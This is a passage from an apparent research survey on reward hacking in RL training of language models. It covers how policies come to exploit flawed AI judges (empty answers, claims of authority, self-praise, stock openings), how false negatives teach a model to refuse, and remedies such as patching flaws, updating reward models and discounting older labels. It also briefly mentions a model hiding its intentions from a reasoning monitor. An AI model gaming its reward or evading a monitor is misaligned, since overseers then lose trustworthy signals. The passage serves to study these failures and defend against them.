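Real judges have many flaws. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a team can predict which one a policy will exploit. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer that AI judges sometimes accept for mathematics problems, such as stray symbols or unsupported claims to be correct. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted each kind, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against the judges.

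The original policy almost never wrote such answers, with only 19 in 174,760 samples. Lyu and colleagues therefore added examples of them to an earlier stage of its training, in amounts that didn't depend on how often the judges accepted them. They could then predict how many answers of each kind would earn a reward per step of training:

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \text{share of the policy's answers} \times \text{share the judge accepts}$$

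where 256 is the number of answers per step. The table gives the figures for one run with two kinds of empty answer.

| Kind of answer | Share of the policy's answers | Share the judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| Explanation without content | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

The judge accepted the empty explanation more often than the claim of authority, but the policy wrote the claim of authority more often and exploited it first, starting at about step 60.

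Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first flaw exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted that flaw in only 6 of the 12 runs, and the policy's frequency alone in only 2. Exploitation also began earlier at higher exposure, with the time to onset roughly halving when exposure doubled.

The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of which flaws the policy would exploit. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each predictor ranked an exploited flaw above an unexploited one, where chance is 50%. Exposure did so 97% of the time and accuracy 38%. On hard problems, the policy learned in all three runs to exploit a judge that was 97.9% accurate, but in only one run to exploit a related judge that was 93.3% accurate. The accuracy test used the policy's ordinary answers, which rarely included the kinds of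 empty answer that the more accurate judge was more likely to accept.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared 12 pairs of judges and policies and found that policies exploited more accurate judges less heavily, with a correlation of −0.69 between accuracy and exploitation. The judge's accuracy didn't clearly predict when exploitation would begin.

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which GRPO helps explain. In a group of eight answers, an empty answer that is the only one to pass gets an advantage of about 2.5. If four honest answers also pass, its advantage is only 0.7. A false positive therefore changes the policy much more on hard problems, where few honest answers pass.

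This also shows that a policy can exploit a trigger that doesn't work every time. The judge accepted answers with the claim of authority 61% of the time, and the policy exploited this because the judge accepted only about 22% of the policy's answers overall. In the arithmetic experiments, honest accuracy could rise to 90%, so a trigger that worked half the time soon became worse than answering honestly.

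The main runs are somewhat artificial, because planted examples made up about a quarter of the earlier training data. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two kinds of answer, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data, and exposure again predicted which flaw the policy exploited first in every run. All the runs used the same small policy, lasted 300 steps and tested only known flaws, so a stronger model might find others.

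### Biases in judging open-ended answers

Judges of open-ended answers usually score them rather than accept or reject them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave such a judge a known bias by adding 0.5 to its score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise, particular words or a particular layout. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and instruction following, using four biases for each.

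The policy began exploiting six of the eight biases between steps 68 and 478. It never exploited the other two, possibly because their features were too rare. Among the six, the policy took longest to exploit features that were associated with worse answers early in training. Features associated with good answers spread sooner because training for quality initially favoured them too.

Training with a faulty judge could leave a model worse than it was before training. On a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, and 36.1 after training with a judge that rewarded self-praise.

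Another AI judge may miss such damage. Self-praise training on the instruction-following data cut the model's score on an instruction benchmark from 31.7 to 23.7. But on a general benchmark where an AI model compares answers, the trained model scored 10.5, almost the same as before training and higher than the 8.5 of the model trained without the added bias. Wang and colleagues suspect the general benchmark's judge shared some of the preferences the trained model had learned to satisfy.

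### When false negatives remove a topic

The arithmetic policy could avoid false negatives by changing the format of its answers. This doesn't work when the judge rejects correct answers because of the question's topic.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say they didn't know. An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer scored 0, and an "I don't know" scored 0.5. In one training set of 750 questions, a Llama model correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but a strict AI judge rejected 11 of those answers.

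Llama then refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals, although it could answer them all before training. Under this judge, refusing scored higher than answering. If only one in 12 correct answers passes, answering scores 0.08 on average, compared with 0.5 for "I don't know". Blocking the words "I don't know" brought back the right capital in 94% of cases, so the knowledge was still there.

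To check the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 training answers. When the verdicts were as lenient overall as an answer key, Llama refused to answer 5% of the questions about new capitals if all 12 had been accepted in training, and 90% if all 12 had been rejected.

Llama's overall accuracy and refusal rate didn't reveal the problem, because it answered more questions on other topics. A majority vote of five judges didn't help either, because the judges shared a bias and still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers.

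So false negatives can harm the policy, not just delay its learning, if the judge rejects every right answer the policy can give but gives some reward for refusals. These experiments used short factual questions, and Yue and Vance couldn't establish whether the effect occurs in open-ended writing.

### Errors that nobody planted

Training against some real judges has made policies collapse completely. Gupta and Joshi describe one run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became a stock opening phrase that the judge accepted as a correct answer. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Training against a model that scores individual reasoning steps reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 71% to 31%.

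Real checkers also produce false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting them in one rule-based mathematics checker raised the policy's final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. This effect is much smaller than the collapses, although the experiments used different tasks and models.

Natural false positives can also be harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied a public set of programming problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. One group of runs was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing about a hundred extra tests per problem. Both groups trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 400 steps.

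The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and about half of the false positives that Zhang inspected were real bugs. But on new problems, the model trained with the weak tests scored only 0.2 points below the other model, which could be chance. The share of false positives didn't grow during training, even when Zhang trained for twice as long.

A likely explanation is that a wrong program that passes one problem's tests is useless for other problems. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had no general trick to learn. Yue and Vance found the same with factual questions. When a judge accepted a particular wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. But when a judge rewarded long answers, answers to new questions got longer in all eight runs. The most dangerous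 false positives are therefore those the policy can trigger on almost any question.

The evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and the policies rarely have more than 32 billion parameters. The same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse did appear in the arithmetic experiments with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, which was trained for only 250 steps. Longer training or more capable policies could reveal flaws that these experiments missed.

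### Patching a known flaw

A frozen judge has a practical advantage because any flaws a team finds before training will still be there during training. Some tests for these flaws don't need human labels. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes rewriting a correct answer in an equivalent form. A checker makes a false negative if it rejects the equivalent version, and a false positive if it accepts a version whose meaning has changed.

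A team also needs to sample the policy's answers, because the harm depends on what the policy writes. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and looked for those that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. The results predicted where false positives would occur during training, with a correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would have removed about half of these false positives. To find false negatives, Yue and Vance recommend taking correct answers from the untrained model and counting how many the judge rejects in each topic.

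Removing one flaw may only lead the policy to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one kind of empty answer. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the kind that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had originally exploited a different flaw and did so again. In the other two, the rule blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited another after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

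Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited flaw in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted answers with the predicted flaw 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's answers overall, so exploiting the flaw gave the policy almost no advantage. A team should therefore patch every flaw with high exposure, starting with those found in answers that the judge accepts much more often than average.

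Retraining the judge on known flaws can provide broader protection. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search still found short strings that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

A team can also use a trusted checker for some of the training steps. In the arithmetic experiments, using a correct checker for one step in ten was enough to make a plateau temporary, but preventing a collapse required using it for half the steps. Even then, the policy usually kept using the trigger, but it learned to combine it with correct working, which satisfied both checkers.

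These remedies depend on information from outside the training run. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that observations made during training are generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that a fixed checker accepts. They propose auditing some of the current policy's answers for correctness and using the results to adjust the updates. In their experiments, these partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

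## Training experiments in which the standard changes

The faulty checkers in those experiments kept the same faults from the first training step to the last. When a standard does change during training, the change can be one of three kinds:

- A team updates the judge to reduce its errors, while the quality it is supposed to measure stays the same.
- The errors wander without getting steadily better or worse, as when a rater likes friendly openings one week and dislikes them the next.
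- People come to want something different, so true quality itself changes.

Any of these can change the scores of an anchor set, so rescoring it doesn't show which one occurred. But how a team should use old ratings depends on the cause. If the team has only improved its judge, human labels from last month are as good as new ones. If people have changed their minds, those labels are out of date. If a rater's standard has drifted, no week's ratings are more reliable than another's, and the team should average over as many weeks as it can.

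### Updating the reward model at every step

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 mathematics problems using three scorers. These were a fixed reward model that compared each response with a reference answer, the same reward model updated at every training step, and a fixed rule-based checker.

With the fixed reward model, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark reached 58%, then fell below 52% after about step 120. Meanwhile, the reward model's scores jumped to nearly 1, the maximum, which suggests that the policy had learned to get high scores for wrong answers. In the table of final results, the policy's accuracy is 29.7%, down from 54.6% before training. With the updated reward model, scores stayed around 0.5 and the policy's final accuracy was 58.05%.

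The updates need labels, which Cooper produces without people:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a problem, and the reward model scores them for the policy's own training.
2. The rule-based checker examines the same answers. One that it accepts, picked at random, becomes the good example.
3. A language model rewrites that answer so that it reaches a wrong result. If the checker rejects the rewritten version, it becomes the bad example. Otherwise the model tries again.
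4. The reward model trains on the pair, which raises the good example's score relative to the bad one's.

If these steps produce no valid pair, the reward model skips that problem.

The rule-based checker suits this job because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. In a test on 1,098 answers, half of them correct, it accepted 3% of the wrong ones but rejected 37% of the correct ones. The reward model is therefore moving towards a standard that neither it nor the policy controls.

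The same checker, which never changed, also worked well as the only scorer. The policy trained with it reached 57.55% on MATH500, half a point below Cooper's. The checker was less accurate than the reward model that failed, at 80% against 89% on the same benchmark, but most of its errors were false negatives, which a policy can often avoid by changing the format of its answers. The experiment shows that updates can make an exploitable reward model usable, but a fixed scorer with few false positives did almost as well.

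The updated reward model's accuracy on that benchmark stayed close to 89.7% throughout training. Benchmark accuracy therefore barely distinguished the reward model that led to a collapse from the one that prevented it.

It isn't obvious why the updates worked, because the reward model's bad examples were altered versions of correct answers, never the policy's own wrong answers. The result also held for a second small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Its average over five benchmarks fell from 38.5% to 24.8% with the fixed reward model and rose to 42.7% with the updated one.

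### Repeated rounds of feedback

Many tasks have no rule-based checker, so new labels have to come from people, who can't supply them at every training step. Teams instead work in rounds. In each round, they collect preferences on the policy's latest answers, train a new reward model and then train the policy against that model.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of this in 2022. In their experiments, a large reward model stood in for people and defined the true score. Policies trained against smaller reward models that had learned from its choices. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the true score followed

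$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much of the optimisation goes into real improvement, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly exploitation lowers the true score. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in earlier sections.) The true score rises to a peak and then falls.

Now suppose the team retrains the reward model so that there are $k$ rounds, each covering a distance of $d/k$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round and the distances add up, the total is

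$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d \log k$. Each extra round adds less than the one before. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$, and going from three to four adds $0.29\,\beta d$.

Those figures are for a fixed total distance. If the team instead trains the policy until its true score peaks, the formula gives a distance of $d = k\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and a true score of $\beta d$. The improvement would then be proportional to the number of rounds, so a hundred rounds would give a hundred times the improvement of one. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail above some number of rounds, but left testing this to later work.

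In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. In each round, this model compared pairs of the policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. They trained a new reward model, about a hundredth of the size, on those comparisons, then trained the policy against the new model for 6,000 steps.

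In the first round, policies that moved far from their starting point had negative true scores. When each round restarted from the original policy, true scores at those distances were positive by the fourth round. But the gains flattened after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four, so extra rounds stopped helping much sooner than the formula's peak would suggest.

Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of using the old labels and found that pooling the labels from every round worked best. Training on only the latest 1,000 worked less well but still much better than stopping after one round, so fresh labels helped even when their number didn't grow. Pooling may have done better only because it used four times as many labels.

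Pooling old and new labels is safe here because the simulated labeller used the same standard throughout, so the oldest labels were as correct as the newest. Real labellers may judge an answer partly against the policy's earlier answers, and pooling would then mix labels based on different standards.

Results also depended on where the policy started each round, and restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. With labels combined in the same way, restarting each time produced steady improvement. Starting from a blend of older and newer policies helped on average, but it didn't fix the runs that had gone furthest wrong.

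Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the shrinking variety of the policy's answers, the lock-in described in the theory section. A team that repairs its reward model may therefore also have to discard the policy that exploited the flawed version.

### Penalties that follow the policy

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, kept the reward model fixed and added a changing list of penalties. Every five steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 read 32 of the policy's recent answers, looked for bad habits that the reward model favoured, and could add one penalty to the list. A smaller AI judge checked every new answer against the list and subtracted 0.5 from the score for each habit it found. A penalty lapsed once none of the sampled answers triggered it.

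The team trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply to counselling patients and to write short stories, with 200 training steps on each task. A separate benchmark for each task measured quality.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
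| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while quality fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". When training also used penalties, quality peaked higher and declined less.

The method can act only on habits that have already begun to spread. "Okay" spread as quickly in the run with penalties as in the run without them, until a penalty named it. The method also relies on an AI model's judgment, without people or an answer key to check it. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and gave the counselling scores in the table, so some of the gain on that task may reflect its preferences.

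Baldo and colleagues then tried a one-off repair. They made about 15,000 pairs of answers in which the worse one showed a habit from the list, added them to the reward model's 30,000 original pairs, and retrained it. Its test accuracy hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new policy against this new fixed standard, the policy exploited it too. The counselling score again rose and then fell, and the habits that appeared were mostly different from the earlier ones.

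### When people change their minds

In all the work so far, the target stayed still. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, consider a target that moves. They adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a pair with preferred answer $a$ and rejected answer $a'$, let

$$h = \tau \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(a')}{\pi_0(a')}$$

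where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the policy before training and $\tau$ is a constant. DPO increases $h$ by minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(h)$ over all pairs, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The non-stationary version gives older pairs less weight:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma(h_i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the date of label $i$, $T$ is the current time, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the value used in most of the language-model experiments, a label loses half its weight every 13 or 14 time steps.

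Son and colleagues simulated changes in preference over 100 time steps and tested the policy on preferences at step 101. In one dataset, the reward model PairRM labelled the pairs up to a certain step, and another, ArmoRM, labelled the later ones. The team varied that step and the share of training pairs on which the two models disagreed. In another dataset, the labels moved gradually from survey answers typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil.

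On the survey data, the discounted method predicted current preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. The gap grew to as much as 20 percentage points when preferences changed suddenly, late in the data, and on most pairs. If the change comes at step 81, only 20% of the labels reflect current preferences, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old ones. Discounting with $\gamma = 0.95$ raises the current labels' share of the total weight to 65%. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

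Some of these tests gave the method an advantage. In a third dataset, where the labeller switched from valuing helpfulness to valuing safety, Son and colleagues set $\gamma$ using the known date of the switch. A real team would have to guess whether and when preferences had changed.

### The cost of discounting

If preferences haven't changed, discounting older feedback loses useful information. With 100 equal time steps and $\gamma = 0.95$, the discounted average is as precise as an ordinary average over 39 steps, so its typical error is about 60% larger than that of an ordinary average over all 100.

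Son and colleagues found no such loss in their test without drift, where the discounted method matched ordinary DPO. Most of their experiments used 10,000 training pairs, which may have been enough for the lost precision not to matter. Their theoretical guarantee does suggest a disadvantage, because for a given total amount of drift, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times for standard methods that assume fixed preferences. However, the guarantees are upper limits on the error, and actual performance may be better.

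Discounting older labels does more harm than pooling when the latest labels are the most biased. In an earlier example, a rater's bias towards friendly openings rose from 0 to 0.4, and pooling the labels raised the share of such openings to 88%. Discounting with $\gamma = 0.95$ gives more weight to the later, more biased labels, so the average bias rises from 0.2 to 0.33 and the share to 96%. If the bias instead falls from 0.4 to 0, discounting reduces the average to 0.07 and the share to 68%.

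Dated labels show that the rater's choices changed in both cases, but they don't show which period's choices were right. If the bias drifts randomly from step to step, no period is better than another, and discounting only increases the remaining error by about 60%.

### The case for freezing the judge

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, froze their judge. They trained chemistry models on tasks that run in two directions, such as describing a molecule in words and identifying the molecule from its description. The policy writes a description, and a frozen copy of the model scores it by the probability it assigns to the original molecule given that description.

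Kong and colleagues argue for freezing the judge because a shifting reward can make it unclear which behaviour earned a score, and can destabilise training. Freezing the judge also makes results easier to interpret, because any rise in the score must come from the policy. They didn't test a judge that learned alongside the policy, so their work doesn't show that freezing works better.

The argument applies more to some training methods than to others. GRPO cancels a change in severity if the same version of the judge scores every answer in a group. Cooper ensures this by scoring each group before it updates the reward model. But GRPO does not cancel a change in the judge's taste, so the policy may spend some steps learning a habit and later steps unlearning it.

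Freezing doesn't prevent exploitation either. In one of Kong and colleagues' tasks, the policy had to work out the ingredients of a reaction from its product. Both are written in the same chemical notation, so the policy could score well by copying the product. A format check blocked this shortcut. The share of exactly correct answers was 32.3% with the check and 15.7% without it.

They also tested a compromise between freezing and updating the judge. The judge stayed frozen while the policy trained, and then the improved model became the judge for the opposite task. Over four such rounds on reaction data, performance improved in both directions.

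Another reason to freeze the judge is that it and the policy may settle on the same mistake if they learn together. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest that as the two adapt to each other, they often stabilise the judge's blind spots instead of removing them. This is part of a general hypothesis about how policies exploit rewards.

In the chemistry task, the model that writes descriptions and the model that reads them could develop a private code if they trained together. The writer might call every ring of carbon atoms a chain, and the reader would learn to turn "chain" back into a ring. They would get a perfect score even though the descriptions were false. A frozen reader makes such a code harder to develop because it keeps interpreting words as it did before training.

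The survey states the hypothesis more strongly than its evidence supports. It cites Wolf and colleagues, but in their experiments the gap between the reward model and the true score narrowed from round to round. It also cites work in which a model learned to hide its intentions from a monitor that read its written reasoning. That work shows a policy adapting to a monitor, but does not show the two converging on a shared error.

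The source of the new labels probably matters more than how often the judge changes. Cooper's labels depended on an answer key, and Wolf and colleagues' labels came from a labeller the policy couldn't influence. If a judge learns only from its own verdicts or the policy's, nothing in the process would correct an error they share.

### Undirected drift against a fixed bias

None of these experiments compares a standard that drifts randomly with a fixed bias of the same size. Son and colleagues' simulated preferences move from one definite standard to another. The arithmetic trigger that worked half the time doesn't test random drift either, because its randomness applied to each answer separately.

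A direct comparison would start with a harmless feature, such as a friendly opening, that appears in half of the policy's answers. When the judge sees the feature, it raises or lowers the answer's score by 0.2. It always raises the score in one set of runs, and in the others it switches direction on different schedules.

The idealised learning rule from the theory section, in which a bias of 0.2 changes the logarithm of the odds by 0.2 per unit of training, gives predictions to test. If the direction is chosen at random for each stretch of $m$ units, then after $n$ units the typical change is

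$$0.2\sqrt{mn}$$

The table gives the predictions for 30 units of training.

| Direction of the bias | Typical final share of friendly openings |
|---|---|
| Always in favour | 99.8% |
| In favour for 15 units, then against for 15 | 50%, after reaching 95% halfway |
| Random for each stretch of 5 units | 92% or 8% |
| Random for each unit | 75% or 25% |

Slow drift acts much like a fixed bias, while fast drift acts more like noise. The experimenters would need to run each random schedule many times and report how widely the results spread, because the average share across runs would be about 50% even if every policy had gone to one extreme or the other.

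The schedule that reverses halfway tests lock-in, which would keep the real policy near 95% after the judge turns against friendly openings.

A second version would use errors the policy can exploit, with a correct checker to measure accuracy. The fixed judge would accept every wrong answer that contains one phrase. The drifting judge would apply the same rule but switch at intervals among several phrases that are equally common at the start and appear in equally bad answers. Both judges would have the same false positive rate on the untrained policy's answers.

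The time between switches would probably determine the result. In the experiments with open-ended answers, policies began to exploit a planted bias between steps 68 and 478. If the judge switched phrases every 10 steps, the policy might never have time to exploit one, but switching every 250 steps could allow the same collapse as a fixed error. A policy might also learn to include all the phrases at once, and then switching would only delay the collapse.
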